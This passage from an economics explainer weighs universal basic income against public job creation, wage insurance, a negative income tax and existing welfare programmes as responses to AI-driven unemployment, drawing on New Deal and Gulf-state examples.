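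The retirement result suggests that part of the harm comes from the expectation that adults of working age should have a job. That expectation might fade if most people were out of work, but it is likely to persist while only six workers in 60 have lost their jobs, and a monthly payment would not remove it. Chan and colleagues conclude that a UBI would be valuable but "highly insufficient". Their review is not exhaustive, and they chose studies by judgement, though they prioritised stronger designs such as natural experiments. The OpenResearch trial also supports their conclusion, since early gains in wellbeing disappeared by the second year.

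Gene Sperling, who ran the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, sees this as a reason to create jobs. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that universal payments undervalue the purpose people find in work and would compete for money with job creation in fields such as care. He adds that workers can bargain for a share of AI's gains only if employers need them. Cash would not restore that bargaining power unless it also raised demand for labour.

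Sperling's main precedent is the New Deal. In 1933, when unemployment was 24.9%, Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that cheques could cost much less than public work, but he chose public work. Sperling cites evidence that people who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, which put young men to work on public land, lived longer and earned 4.6% more over their lives. Those men later entered an economy with demand for their labour, so the earnings gain may not carry over to one where AI is widespread.

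The Gulf states are a more recent example of large-scale public employment. In 2001, most of them employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector. Chan and colleagues find that such jobs can sustain high wellbeing, but people come to expect more pay than private employers offer and depend on the state to keep providing it. Public jobs also help only if the work is worth doing. Looking after lonely old people would probably be worthwhile even if a robot could do it, but filling in forms that software could complete would not.

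### Who the targeted schemes miss

Supporters of UBI reply that schemes for laid-off workers leave out many of the people AI harms. A graduate who never gets a first job has no previous wage to insure. If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's figures suggest, graduates could be among the first to suffer. Someone who left work to care for a parent and can't find a job on returning would not usually qualify either.

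A negative income tax would reach both of them if it were based only on their own incomes. If it also counted a partner's income, a carer married to a well-paid engineer might get nothing. A UBI would give the carer an independent income, which matters because Chan and colleagues find that depending on a partner's money can make it harder to leave an unhappy relationship.

The targeted schemes also miss people who keep their jobs at lower pay. In the earlier case where all 60 workers keep their jobs but earn only $54,000, unemployment insurance, ordinary wage insurance and the negative income tax would pay them nothing, while the UBI would more than cover the loss. A government could extend wage insurance to cover any fall in pay, but employers could then cut wages and leave taxpayers to make up part of the difference.

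The reply is also right that most targeted help depends on there being jobs to return to. Wage insurance pays nothing to people no firm will hire, and unemployment insurance usually requires people to keep applying. But there are answers other than UBI. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, argues that the solutions to insecurity already exist and that more productive technology makes them easier to carry out. Most Americans have no job at any given time, because they are children, retired, caring for someone or otherwise out of work. Existing welfare programmes, such as unemployment benefits and guaranteed health care, already support societies like this.

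If the jobs never came back, a government could drop both the time limit on unemployment benefits and the requirement to look for work. Benefits based on old wages would then preserve pay differences from jobs that no longer existed. If benefits replaced half of past wages, a lawyer who had earned $200,000 would collect $100,000 a year indefinitely, while someone who finished law school a year after the layoffs would get nothing.
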